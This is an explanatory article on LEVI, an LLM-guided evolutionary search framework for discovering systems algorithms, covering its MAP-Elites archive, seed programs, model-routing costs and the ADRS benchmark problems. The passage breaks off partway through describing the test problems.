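# LEVI: a cheaper framework for discovering algorithms with AI

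## LEVI and the search method it builds on

LEVI is an open-source program that uses large language models to discover algorithms. Temoor Tanveer, an independent researcher, built it and published it in 2026. The user supplies a problem and a way of scoring answers. Language models then write candidate programs, LEVI tests and scores each one, and the models build on the better candidates in the next round. Other programs already worked this way, but most ran on frontier models, the strongest and most expensive language models available at the time. LEVI gives most of the work to small, cheap models. *Stronger Search Architectures Can Substitute for Larger LLMs for AlphaEvolve* (Tanveer, 2026) reports that LEVI beat the best published results of five rival frameworks on six of seven test problems from computer-systems research, at roughly a third to a seventh of the cost on most of them.

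### The search loop

The method is called LLM-guided evolutionary search, where LLM stands for large language model. It developed from genetic programming, in which a computer makes random changes to programs and keeps the variants that do better. Random changes usually break code, but a language model can make changes with a purpose, such as replacing one sorting rule with another. *AdaEvolve* (2026), a paper on one of LEVI's rivals, distinguishes the two methods in this way.

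The documentation for LEVI introduces the loop with the toy problem of packing six items (sizes 4, 8, 1, 4, 2 and 1) into bins that hold 10 each, with as little wasted space as possible. The user writes one sentence describing the task, which LEVI copies into its prompts, and the first line of a Python function, `pack(items, bin_capacity)`, which fixes the inputs and leaves the body for the search to fill in. The user also chooses a language model (here, a small one from OpenAI) and sets a spending limit of two dollars.

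The remaining input is the scoring function, the code that runs a candidate and returns a number saying how good it is. Here it runs `pack` on the six items, adds up the empty space in all the bins that come back, and subtracts the total from 100. Nothing else in the search defines a good packing. Worked out by hand, four possible candidates would score as follows:

| What the candidate does | Bins it returns | Wasted space | Score |
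|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every item its own bin | six bins, one item each | 40 | 60 |
| Fills one bin at a time and never goes back | 4; 8+1; 4+2+1 | 10 | 90 |
| Puts each item in the first bin with room | 4+1+4+1; 8+2 | 0 | 100 |
| Throws everything into one bin | 4+8+1+4+2+1 | −10 | 110 |

The bottom row shows an illegal packing that scores better than the perfect one, because the toy scoring function never checks that a bin holds 10 or less and so counts an overfull bin as negative waste. The example is only meant to show the syntax, and anyone with a real packing problem would add the missing check. But without it, the search would keep the illegal packing, because the scoring function is its only source of information about what the user wants.

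Once the inputs are in place, the loop runs without the user. LEVI picks a parent program from its archive of candidates and sends a language model the task text and the parent's code and score, asking for a better version. Each such call is a mutation. By default, the prompt usually also includes a second program from the archive, for ideas. LEVI then evaluates the new candidate by running the scoring function on it in a separate process, with a default time limit of 60 seconds. Smaller models often write code that crashes or never finishes, and the separate process keeps a bad candidate from stopping the whole run. If the new program earns a place in the archive, it can serve as a parent later. The cycle repeats until the money runs out, and LEVI returns the highest-scoring program.

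In the packing problem, the second program in the table still has room for 6 in its first bin when the next item of size 4 arrives, but it can't go back to that bin. A model shown this program might change it to allow returning to earlier bins, which produces the third program and a score of 100. This improvement would take a single mutation, while real problems take hundreds.

Selection, the choice of parent, is the step that needs the most thought. A search that always picks the best candidate tends to get stuck, because small edits to a program mostly produce programs of the same kind. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the placement of language models on graphics processors (GPUs). Refining a rule that sends each model to the least loaded processor soon stopped helping, and further progress required treating the task as a bin-packing problem. A search that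 had kept only versions of the least-loaded rule would have had nothing else to build on. For this reason, every framework in the field keeps some candidates that are not the best and gives them a chance to become parents. LEVI picks parents at random, with better odds for higher-scoring candidates, according to its project page, *LEVI*.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) divides the same loop into five parts: a prompt generator, a solution generator, an evaluator, storage and a solution selector. Only the solution generator has to be a language model. The user supplies most of the evaluator. The other three parts, along with the scheduling that keeps everything busy, make up the harness, which LEVI tries to improve.

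### From FunSearch to the open frameworks

This line of work begins with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that improved on known results in mathematics. Its best-known result is on the cap set problem, which is to find the most points that a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. FunSearch did this without a frontier-scale model. In 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which applied the loop to larger bodies of code and used stronger models.

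*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a report on AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, reduces the system to a generator, which mutates some of the better programs in the population, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the database, which keeps the population varied by using islands or a method called MAP-Elites. Islands are separate populations that develop side by side, so that one early success does not take over all of them. MAP-Elites groups programs by measured traits, such as length or complexity, and keeps the best program in each group.

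In *LEVI*, a post on the blog of a Berkeley research group, Tanveer points out that the FunSearch team reported no benefit from larger models and that only AlphaEvolve benefited from them. Tanveer takes this as a sign that open-source developers choose the strongest model too quickly. This history only partly supports that view. A modest model can be enough for a new mathematical result, as FunSearch shows, but AlphaEvolve's results show that a larger model does help once the harness can make use of it.

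Google DeepMind kept AlphaEvolve proprietary, and other developers wrote open frameworks. The LEVI paper compares LEVI with five of them. These five use the same loop and differ mainly in what they store and how they choose what to mutate.

OpenEvolve follows AlphaEvolve most closely. It keeps programs on islands and also keeps an archive of high-scoring ones. For each island, it picks a parent by exploring, by drawing on the archive, or at random.

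GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) began as a tool for improving prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, but it also works on code. It keeps a pool of candidates and records each one's score on every test example. A candidate can become a parent if it has the top score on at least one example and no other candidate scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Its chance of being chosen rises with the number of examples on which it has the top score. A candidate that does well on one hard example can therefore be chosen despite a poor average score.

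ShinkaEvolve, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, spreads a fixed-size archive of programs over several islands. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) give each program a weight that is the product of two numbers. The first rises as the program's score climbs above the median. The second is 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of offspring the program already has, so good programs with few offspring get more chances to produce new ones. When new code looks too much like old code, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful before the framework evaluates the new code.

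AdaEvolve gives each island its own archive and tracks how much the island has improved recently. It picks parents mostly in proportion to their scores when an island is improving, and more often at random when the island has stalled. It also uses recent gains to choose which island receives the next share of the budget.

EvoX evolves its search strategy as well as its candidates. A strategy is the rules for choosing parents and for asking a language model to change them. EvoX stores every candidate it has evaluated, and it separately stores past strategies with a record of how well each one worked. When the best score stops rising, a language model writes a new strategy.

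### The ADRS group and the price of a run

AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS) is the name of both an approach and the group that promotes it. According to its website, the group is an initiative of the Sky Computing Lab at the University of California, Berkeley. "Systems" refers to the infrastructure that other software runs on, such as databases, networks, cloud scheduling and the servers that run language models. Much of the research in this area involves finding a faster or cheaper algorithm for a known task.

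Cheng and colleagues, who belong to the group, argue that such work suits automated search unusually well. Researchers can find out whether a new scheduler is better by running it on a sample workload and measuring its performance. They can also easily check that it hasn't broken anything by confirming that it placed all the jobs. The code is often short enough for a person to read, and tests on simulators take few resources. In a survey of more than thirty systems researchers, designing and evaluating solutions took up about 40 percent of research time, and the loop automates both.

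The group tested OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten research problems, using GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro with a cap of 100 iterations per run. Cheng and colleagues list costs of at most $15 to $30 per problem and running times of one to eight hours. In an earlier post, ADRS (2025) reported that most of its discoveries took under 12 hours and cost less than $20. Tanveer quotes $15 to $30 as the price of a frontier-model run, which matches the list in *Let the Barbarians In*. The figures in that list are ceilings, so the actual costs may have been lower.

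Cheng and colleagues present these sums as modest and evidence that the approach is practical. For a research project intended to produce a publication, $30 is very little. Tanveer's post for the same group describes current frameworks as too expensive. The two views are compatible because they concern different uses.

Under the older approach, researchers run a search once and publish the algorithm, and companies adapt it. Tanveer wants each company to search for its own algorithm, fitted to its own traffic, hardware and service targets, and to search again whenever any of these change. The idea is modeled on the automatic checks that software teams already run on every change to their code. One of Tanveer's examples is a company that re-optimizes its cloud scheduler every night. For one algorithm, this would cost between about $5,500 and $11,000 a year at $15 to $30 a run, or about $1,600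 at the $4.50 that LEVI spent on most of its test problems.

Even with cheap models, this plan still needs a scoring function that reflects the live system, and each evaluation has to be quick. Tanveer concedes that a larger model makes more sense when a single evaluation takes an hour, because each call then matters more.

Tanveer also had a personal motive. In *Levi*, the post announcing LEVI on the forum Hacker News, Tanveer (posting as ttanv, 2026) wrote of being unable to afford hundreds of calls to Claude Opus, an expensive Anthropic model, for every experiment.

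### Authorship and dates

LEVI is not necessarily a Berkeley product, even though the first public account of it appeared on the ADRS blog, around 20 March 2026. The post is credited to Tanveer "and the ADRS Team", but that wording is common in the series and also appears on an article by engineers at the software company Datadog. ADRS's overview of its own tools, *AI-Driven Research at Berkeley*, covers GEPA, AdaEvolve and EvoX but not LEVI, although the overview may be older than the post.

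The research paper followed in May 2026 and lists Tanveer as sole author, with the affiliation "independent researcher." The project page is dated June 2026, and the Hacker News announcement went up on 8 June, after what Tanveer described as about six months of work.

So LEVI is an outsider's project that the ADRS group featured on its blog and supplied with test problems. The group had no obvious reason to favor it, because GEPA, one of the frameworks LEVI is said to beat in the March post, comes largely from Berkeley. However, the measurements are Tanveer's own, and a post on the group's blog is not an independent replication.

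LEVI also grew between the two accounts. The March post covers only code and compares LEVI with OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve. Its two main ideas are keeping a more varied archive and splitting work between small and large models. By June, LEVI had a version for prompts and a third idea, which was to use fewer test runs, and the comparison included AdaEvolve and EvoX. The June announcement also offered a way to run LEVI through Claude Code and Codex, the coding assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI.

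### The case for a better harness

Tanveer argues that a better harness can substitute for a larger model, and that the dependence on frontier models is "largely an artifact" of how existing frameworks direct their effort rather than a requirement of the method itself. Tanveer acknowledges that LEVI still sends a small share of its calls to a stronger model, for when the search needs an entirely new approach. The argument is based on three kinds of waste.

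Tanveer's account starts with the loss of diversity. When an archive fills up with variants of one algorithm, every parent belongs to the same family, and so do most of the offspring. To escape, the search needs a model with broad enough knowledge to propose something unrelated. A frontier model in such a framework both writes good code and supplies the variety that the archive has failed to keep, and the user pays frontier prices for both. Tanveer regards islands, similarity filters and language-model judges as repairs made after diversity has been lost.

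That description fits ShinkaEvolve's filter, which uses extra model calls to spot near-duplicates. It fits GEPA less well, because GEPA's selection rule itself preserves specialists. In the March post, Tanveer makes a narrower and more convincing objection to GEPA, which is that scores on individual examples cannot distinguish two programs that perform alike but work in quite different ways. OpenEvolve relies on features of the code, which have the opposite weakness, since two programs with different numbers of loops may behave identically. LEVI's archive can use both kinds of information.

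The next kind of waste is paying frontier-model prices for small edits. Most mutations change a constant, swap one data structure for another or tidy up a special case, and a small model can do that. Only a few change the basic shape of an algorithm. Tanveer complains that existing frameworks pay the same high price for both. ShinkaEvolve is a partial exception. It estimates, as it runs, how much each model's mutations improve on what came before, and shifts its calls toward the better models. But the estimate ignores price and does not distinguish small edits from large ones. LEVI separates the two in advance and sends roughly nine in ten calls to a small model.

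The last kind, repeated scoring on redundant examples, matters most for prompts. Testing a prompt means running it on many examples, and each run, or rollout, takes one or more model calls. Scores are useful only for comparing candidates, so rollouts on twenty examples that every candidate passes add nothing. In GEPA, Agrawal and colleagues first try a new prompt on a small batch and run it on the full validation set only if it improves on its parent there. Tanveer's claim that existing practice scores every candidate on the full set is therefore overstated for this method. Prompts that pass the first test are still scored on the full set, and LEVI tries to reduce that scoring with a proxy benchmark, a small subset of the examples that ranks candidates much as the full set would.

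## How LEVI searches: the archive, the seeds and the two kinds of model

A LEVI run begins by collecting a deliberately varied stock of programs, whose measurements LEVI uses to lay out its archive. The rest of the budget goes on improving them, mostly through a small language model and occasionally through a stronger one. With the default settings in the documentation for LEVI, the work divides up like this:

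| Step | Default | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 4 programs, each meant to differ from the earlier ones | Stronger |
| Seed variants | 20 per seed | Small |
| Archive | 50 cells, one program in each | None |
| Ordinary mutation | 1 parent, plus 1 other program for ideas | Small |
| Paradigm shift | After every 10 evaluations, with 3 programs as examples | Stronger |
| Variants of the new program | 3 per paradigm shift | Small |
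| Lessons from failed programs | After every 50 evaluations | Small |

The main small model in Tanveer's runs was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has about 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only about 3 billion of them at each step. The stronger model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which is fairly cheap compared with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, the models used in the published runs of rival frameworks.

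### Seeds

Most frameworks start from a single program, and Tanveer argues that they spend their early budget moving away from it. LEVI spends a little money up front to avoid this. It asks the stronger model for a program, then for another that uses a different algorithm, and continues until it has four seeds. Each new request includes the code of the earlier seeds. If an attempt fails, LEVI includes the failure in the next request so the model can avoid the same mistake.

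The prompt rules out new constants and reordered logic. It tells the model to identify the algorithm each existing seed uses, then look for information in the problem that none of them uses. For bin packing, an acceptable set might be a program that puts each item in the first bin with room, one that pairs small items with large ones, one that tries every arrangement, and one that starts from a random packing and swaps items. Four versions of the first program, each taking the items in a different order, would not be acceptable.

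The small model then writes 20 variants of each seed, which gives 84 programs if all of them run. If a user supplies a working program, LEVI will generate varied programs from it at this stage.

LEVI keeps weak seeds if they are distinct, partly because small edits rarely turn one kind of algorithm into another. A poor example of an unusual algorithm may therefore be the only starting point for exploring that kind. LEVI also uses the weak seeds to gauge how widely programs for this problem can vary. If every seed had two loops, LEVI couldn't determine whether a program with five was slightly or very unusual.

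*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) describes another LLM-guided search with a varied opening phase of 50 iterations. That search stores every valid program, however poor, so good programs never replace interesting ones. LEVI keeps at most 50 programs, so it needs a rule for which ones to drop.

### MAP-Elites and its Voronoi version

The rule comes from MAP-Elites, a search method that predates today's language models. Mouret and Clune (2015) explain it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* using the example of robot design. An ordinary search would look for the fastest robot. In MAP-Elites, the user also chooses other properties, such as height and weight, and divides each into ranges. This produces a grid with one cell for tall, heavy robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on. The method then looks for the fastest robot in each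 cell.

It starts by generating random designs, measuring them and putting each in the cell that matches its height and weight. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the robot there and measures the copy. If the copy's matching cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the copy takes that place. Otherwise, the method discards it. A slow robot can therefore survive the whole run if no faster robot of similar height and weight turns up.

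Keeping slow robots can help the search find fast ones, because the route to a much better design often passes through worse ones. A changed copy can land in a different cell from its parent, so the best tall robot may descend from a short one. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together gave better results in each cell than searching them separately. They describe their own data as preliminary.

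The grid becomes unworkable as the number of measurements grows. With five ranges per measurement, two measurements give 25 cells, six give 15,625 and ten give almost 10 million. LEVI's default is four measurements, but Tanveer says it usually uses 6 to 10. A cheap run produces a few thousand programs, so nearly every program on a grid that large would get its own cell without competing, and the archive would keep almost everything.

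Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) solved this in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites* by setting the number of cells in advance. Their version, CVT-MAP-Elites, treats a candidate's measurements as the coordinates of a point. It picks one random point per cell as a center, or centroid, and scatters many more sample points through the same space. It then assigns each sample to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average position of its samples, and repeats these two steps until the centroids are well spread out.

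Each cell in this version is a Voronoi region, the region closer to one centroid than to any other. The method places a new candidate in the cell with the nearest centroid. If b is the candidate's point and c₁ to c₅₀ are the centroids, this is the cell i for which the distance ‖b − cᵢ‖ is smallest. Everything else works as in MAP-Elites, including the rule that each cell keeps only its best candidate. Vassiliades and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. Neither they nor Mouret and Clune had programs written by language models in mind.

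LEVI's one change is to base the centroids on the seed programs instead of spreading them evenly. This puts the cells where programs are likely to fall. Even spacing would waste most of the 50 cells, because many combinations of measurements rarely occur and some are impossible. A program with no loops, for example, can't have loops nested three deep.

The disadvantage is that the layout depends on the programs the models wrote in the first few minutes. LEVI has a fixed number of cells, so a later program unlike any seed still goes in the nearest cell, where it may have to compete with a program it has little in common with. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) describes a variant of CVT-MAP-Elites that avoids this problem by adding a new cell when a candidate is far from every existing centroid, up to a maximum number of cells. A candidate counts as far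 if its distance to the nearest centroid is greater than 90 percent of the distances between existing centroids.

The same variant also protects against lucky scores. It keeps three evaluations for each stored candidate, compares medians, and regularly retests some stored candidates. LEVI's documentation lists no equivalent. This doesn't matter for the bin-packing example, where a program always gets the same score. But if the score depends on running time, which varies from run to run, one unusually fast measurement could keep a mediocre program in its cell in place of a better one.

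### What LEVI measures

A candidate's descriptor is the list of measurements that determines its place in the archive. By default, LEVI counts a program's loops, `if` statements and arithmetic operations, and records how deeply the loops are nested. It gets these numbers by analyzing the code without running it. The documentation lists 14 such features, including the number of function calls, comparisons and numeric constants. Its advice to users is to pick the ones likely to differ between good solutions to their problem.

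A descriptor can also include what a program does when it runs. In a job-scheduling example from the documentation, the scoring function returns separate results for tight and loose deadlines along with the overall score. If the descriptor includes both results, a program that is good at tight deadlines and one that is good at loose deadlines can occupy different cells even if their code looks alike. Tanveer used this kind of behavior on three of the seven test problems.

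For comparison, *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search with OpenEvolve for better rules for what a language model can drop from its working memory. That search filed programs by code length and by how much their code differed from other code, as measured by a neural network. Neither measures how a program performs on different kinds of input.

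Users can also write their own measurements. One example in the documentation looks for certain words in the code and returns 1 for programs that use a heap (a data structure for finding the smallest item quickly), 2 for those that sort and 3 for those that use a queue. This describes the algorithm more directly than counting loops does, but the numbering arbitrarily puts heap programs nearer to sorting programs than to queue programs.

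Raw measurements come in very different sizes. The length of a program might vary by thousands of characters while the nesting of its loops varies from 0 to 3, so length alone would decide which centroid was nearest. LEVI therefore puts each measurement x through two steps:

- z = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation
- coordinate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The z-score shows how many standard deviations the program is from the average of those seen so far. The other formula, a sigmoid, converts the z-score to a value between 0 and 1, with an average program at 0.5. Extreme values end up close to 0 or 1, so one enormous program can't greatly extend the range. LEVI updates the mean and standard deviation as new programs arrive, using Welford's method, which doesn't need the old values. Because of these updates, the same program can have slightly different coordinates early and late in a run.

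### A worked example

This example uses the bin-packing problem from the previous section, with six items of sizes 4, 8, 1, 4, 2 and 1, bins that hold 10, and a score of 100 minus the wasted space. The user has added the missing check for overfull bins. To keep the arithmetic short, the descriptor has only two measurements, the number of loops and the number of `if` statements. The programs so far average 2 loops with a standard deviation of 1, and 3 `if` statements with a standard deviation of 2. Cell A has its centroid at (0.50, 0.30) and cell B at (0.25, 0.25). Both are empty, and the other 48 cells are too far away to affect the example.

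First fit, the program that puts each item in the first bin with room, needs a loop over the items, a loop over the bins and one `if`. Its z-scores are 0 for loops and −1 for `if` statements, and the sigmoid turns these into 0.50 and 0.27. Its distance is 0.03 from A's centroid and 0.25 from B's, so it goes into A. Four programs arrive in this order:

| Program | Loops | `if`s | Coordinates | Cell | Score | Outcome |
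|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 2 | 1 | (0.50, 0.27) | A | 100 | Kept, because A is empty |
| First fit with a check for items of size zero | 2 | 2 | (0.50, 0.38) | A | 100 | Discarded, because it is no better |
| Fill one bin at a time and never go back | 1 | 1 | (0.27, 0.27) | B | 90 | Kept, because B is empty |
| Pair the smallest item with the largest | 1 | 1 | (0.27, 0.27) | B | 90 | Discarded, because it is no better |

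LEVI discards the near-copy of first fit despite its perfect score, because MAP-Elites keeps the existing program when scores tie within a cell. The program that fills one bin at a time scores only 90, but it stays available as a parent because it is alone in its cell. An archive that kept the two highest-scoring programs would have kept first fit and its near-copy instead.

The bottom row shows where the method can fail. Pairing the smallest item with the largest gives bins of 1+8, 1+4 and 2+4, which waste 10 units of space. This is a different algorithm from filling one bin at a time, and a few more edits might lead to different programs. But the two programs have the same number of loops, the same number of `if` statements and the same score, so LEVI discards whichever arrives later. Counting arithmetic operations or comparing scores on other sets of items might distinguish them.

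Conversely, adding a pointless loop to first fit could move it to a new cell, where it would count as a different program. The descriptor, a handful of code counts, is only a rough guide to the algorithm. Tanveer's statement that the Voronoi regions "naturally cluster solutions into algorithmic families" holds only as far as the descriptor reflects the algorithm.

### Choosing a parent

MAP-Elites picks each occupied cell with equal probability. LEVI instead uses softmax, so the probability of picking a program with score s is proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. Lower temperatures favor the best programs more strongly.

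LEVI runs several mutations in parallel. Tanveer says they have different temperatures, so that some focus on the leading programs while others range more widely. The defaults are 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. LEVI's documentation gives the same four numbers as temperatures for the language model, which set how randomly it chooses words. The two accounts don't make clear whether each number controls the choice of programs, the choice of words, or both.

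The effect of the rule depends heavily on the scale of the scores. Suppose the archive holds three bin-packing programs with scores of 100, 90 and 60. Their chances of being the next parent, with the original scores and with the same scores divided by 100, would be:

| Scores | Temperature | Best program | Middle program | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 60 | 1.2 | 99.98% | 0.02% | almost 0 |
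| 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.3 | 50.5% | 36.2% | 13.3% |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 | 1.2 | 37.9% | 34.9% | 27.2% |

When scores range from 0 to 100, sampling at even the highest of the four temperatures almost always picks the best program as the parent, so the rest of the archive is rarely used. The documentation uses scales of 0 to 100 and 0 to 1,000 in its examples and doesn't mention rescaling. Unless LEVI rescales scores internally, returning scores between 0 and 1 would work better.

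*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* applies softmax to ranks, so the best program's advantage over the runner-up in selection doesn't depend on the size of its lead or the units of the score. LEVI also offers other selection rules, including a uniform one like that of MAP-Elites and one that takes account of separate results, such as the tight-deadline and loose-deadline scores.

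### Ordinary mutations

Most calls prompt the small model to make one targeted improvement to the parent. The model normally returns the whole program, but for long programs, users can set it to return only the lines to change.

LEVI also tries to limit how much broken code small models produce. After every 50 evaluations, a small model reads a summary of recent crashes, timeouts and invalid programs and writes a short list of lessons, which LEVI adds to later prompts. LEVI can also tune its instructions before the search starts by trying several wordings on the user's problem and keeping the one that leads to the best scores. This tuning takes one to three minutes and is off by default, but the documentation recommends it for anyone using small models.

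By default, four workers request new programs while four processes evaluate the ones that have arrived, so neither side waits for the other. The two sides should run at about the same speed. If the models produce programs much faster than they can be evaluated, the queue grows and the search keeps choosing parents before its latest programs have been scored.

LEVI can also test a candidate on a few inputs first, and it skips the full evaluation if the quick score is less than 0.8 times the best score so far. According to the documentation, this filter is on by default but has no quick inputs set, and Tanveer left it off in the benchmark runs. A similar filter avoided many full evaluations in the OpenEvolve search for memory rules, where only 30 to 40 percent of the programs that reached a test on 2 percent of the benchmark passed it.

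For LEVI, though, the filter conflicts with the purpose of the archive. Once the best bin-packing program has scored 100, a different kind of program that scores 60 is rejected, even if its cell is empty. The filter also works only with positive scores. If the best score so far is −100, the threshold is −80, and LEVI would reject a candidate that scored −90 even though it was the best yet.

### Paradigm shifts

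LEVI regularly prompts the stronger model for an algorithm unlike any in the archive, a step called a "paradigm shift." Its name in the settings is "punctuated equilibrium," a term from biology for long periods of little change broken by short bursts of evolution.

After every ten evaluations, LEVI sorts the descriptors of all the programs in the archive into three groups using k-means, a standard method that puts nearby points together. It sends the best program from each group to Gemini 3 Flash, with instructions to identify the strategy behind each program, think about which strategies are missing, and write a program that uses one of those.

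The request is for working code because Tanveer found that a small model has too many decisions to make when it is given only a suggestion in words, such as "try simulated annealing" (a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end). Code that already contains the rule for accepting worse solutions gives the small model something to improve.

LEVI evaluates the new program and applies the usual rule for entering the archive. If the program gets in, the small model writes three variants that keep its main idea but change constants, secondary rules and the handling of special cases. These variants matter because the first version of a new algorithm often has badly chosen constants.

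LEVI doesn't make variants of a new program that fails to enter the archive. A program with a good idea can still be rejected if its cell already holds a well-tuned program with a higher score. The pairing program in the worked example would have been rejected this way. LEVI protects a new program with an unusual idea only if the program's measurements are also unusual.

Tanveer's accounts differ on when paradigm shifts happen. In the June post, they happen at fixed intervals and also "on stagnation," meaning when the score stops improving. But the documentation lists a setting only for the interval, and the detailed trigger rule has no test for stagnation. The rule requires paradigm shifts to be switched on, the number of evaluations to be a multiple of the interval, and no shift to have already happened at that number, so users can expect only the fixed schedule.

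EvoX changes its strategy when progress stops, whereas LEVI follows a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule is simpler, but it means paying for new algorithms while small edits are still working well. On one test problem, LEVI did slightly better without the stronger model.

### What the calls cost

Tanveer used all the models through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. It charged by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. A million tokens cost $0.09 to send to Qwen3-30B-A3B and $0.30 to receive from it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the prices were $0.50 and $3.00.

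Suppose each call sends 5,000 tokens and receives 2,000. A Qwen call then costs $0.00045 for the input and $0.0006 for the output, or $0.00105 in all. A Gemini call costs $0.0025 plus $0.006, or $0.0085, which is about eight times as much. LEVI's usual budget of $4.50 would buy the following:

| Calls that go to Gemini | Average cost per call | Calls for $4.50 | Gemini's share of the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
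| None | $0.00105 | about 4,290 | 0% |
| 1 in 18 | $0.00146 | about 3,070 | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | $0.00180 | about 2,510 | 47% |
| 1 in 5 | $0.00254 | about 1,770 | 67% |
| All | $0.00850 | about 530 | 100% |

The 1-in-10 row matches the default settings, if the new program and its variants count toward the next ten evaluations. Each group of ten then contains one Gemini call, up to three variants and at least six ordinary mutations. Across experiments, Tanveer varied the interval from 5 to 18 evaluations depending on how tight the budget was, and the table covers that range.

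With the default settings, one call in ten goes to Gemini, and these calls account for nearly half the cost. To reduce the cost of a run further, a user could choose an even cheaper small model or make paradigm shifts less frequent. At these prices, a free small model would reduce the average cost of a call by 53 percent, while sending Gemini's calls to Qwen instead would reduce it by 42 percent. Running a small model on the user's own machine would save less than 53 percent, because it still requires hardware and electricity.

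The four Gemini calls and 80 Qwen calls in the seed phase come to about 12 cents, or less than 3 percent of the budget. The actual cost would be a little higher because each request for a seed includes all the earlier seeds.

Qwen's lower price also offsets a high failure rate. If only one in eight of its programs worked, each working program would cost about as much as one from Gemini, assuming all of Gemini's programs worked.

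LEVI counts calls to models on the user's own machine as free unless the user enters a price for them. Without a price, a run that uses only local models would never reach its dollar limit. Users can also limit the time or the number of evaluations.

### How the parts depend on each other

The small model is cheap to run, but it tends to repeat a few common patterns. LEVI discards most of its near-copies of the best program because they land in a cell that already holds a program as good. Each discarded copy wastes about a tenth of a cent and the time for one evaluation, but the archive stays as varied as it was. If the archive kept only the highest-scoring programs, these near-copies would soon crowd out everything else.

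The archive in turn needs many candidates. With 50 cells, 2,510 calls allow about 50 attempts per cell, while 530 calls to Gemini alone would allow about 11. With so few attempts, many cells would still hold the first program placed in them. Tanveer writes that routing most calls to a small model makes a varied archive practical on a small budget.

Paradigm shifts take their examples from the archive. If the archive contained only versions of first fit, each of the three groups would supply a version of first fit, and the stronger model would get no information about which other algorithms the search had already tried. The seeds provide the initial variety and determine where the cells are. In Tanveer's tests, removing the seed phase did more harm than simplifying the descriptor.

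If the descriptor doesn't distinguish algorithms well, near-copies survive in separate cells, different algorithms push each other out, and the three examples for a paradigm shift may all work the same way. A user with an unusual problem would probably gain more from choosing the measurements well than from adjusting any other setting.

LEVI's design also depends on quick evaluations, as Tanveer acknowledges. The mixed budget in the table produces nearly five times as many candidates as Gemini alone, and LEVI has to run almost all of them. If an evaluation takes one second and four run at a time, testing the mixed budget's 2,510 candidates takes about ten minutes, and testing Gemini's 530 takes about two. If an evaluation takes an hour, as it might when each candidate is a way of training a model, the mixed run takes about 26 days and the Gemini run about five and a half.

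Evaluations that cost money have a similar effect. If each evaluation costs one cent, a candidate costs about 1.2 cents in total from the mixed run and about 1.9 cents from Gemini, so the mixed run's cost advantage shrinks from nearly fivefold to about 1.6-fold. At higher evaluation prices, the better choice depends mainly on how many attempts each model needs to find an improvement, rather than on the price of a call.

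## The seven test problems and the programs LEVI found

The seven problems in LEVI's main comparison come from the ADRS test set. Each is a decision that data centers or their customers make repeatedly, such as which machine to use for a job. A simulator carries out a candidate's decisions and returns a number, which Tanveer calls the native metric. Each problem has its own scale, and higher is better on all except Cloudcast.

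| Problem | What the program decides | Native metric |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | How to route data from one cloud region to several others | Total transfer fees |
| EPLB | How many copies of each part of a model to make, and which GPU each copy goes on | Evenness of the load, combined with the program's speed |
| LLM-SQL | The order of a table's rows and columns | Share of text a language model can reuse, with a small penalty for slowness |
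| Prism | Which GPU each of several language models goes on | Memory pressure on the worst-off GPU, converted so that less pressure scores higher |
| Transaction scheduling | The order in which a database runs a batch of transactions | Total running time, converted so that shorter times score higher |
| Spot-S | Whether a job waits, uses a cheap machine or uses an expensive one | Savings compared with always using expensive machines |
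| Spot-M | The same, plus which region to use | The same |

### How the problems work

In Cloudcast, the program looks for the cheapest network of relays for sending a file to several cloud regions. Cloud companies charge for data that leaves a region, so sending a file separately from the United States to three European regions means paying for the Atlantic crossing three times. If a crossing costs 9 cents per gigabyte and a copy between European regions costs 2 cents, three crossings cost 27 cents per gigabyte, while one crossing and two local copies cost 13. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a search on this problem stalled after eight iterations. The score rose by 48 percent once the researchers suggested a shared route in the prompt.

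EPLB stands for Expert Parallelism Load Balancer. Many large language models contain smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Some experts are used much more often than others, so some GPUs are overloaded while others sit idle. The program can copy heavily used experts and has to place all the copies on GPUs. The simulator measures balance as the average GPU load divided by the highest. If four GPUs have loads of 10, 10, 10 and 20, the average is 12.5 and the balance is 12.5 ÷ 20, or 0.625.

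Popularity changes with users' requests, so the program also has to be fast. According to Cheng and colleagues, an open-source program from the Chinese company DeepSeek took 693 milliseconds to reach a balance of 0.66. A private program from an unnamed frontier lab reached the same balance in 19.5 milliseconds, and a program that ShinkaEvolve found reached it in 1.51 milliseconds.

LLM-SQL concerns database queries that send every row of a table to a language model, for example to ask whether each movie review is positive. The model keeps its intermediate results for text it has already read in a store known as the KV cache. If the next prompt starts with the same text, the model can reuse those results up to the first difference. It therefore helps to put columns with many repeated values first and to keep similar rows together. The scoring formula is:

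score = 0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 ÷ (1 + running time)

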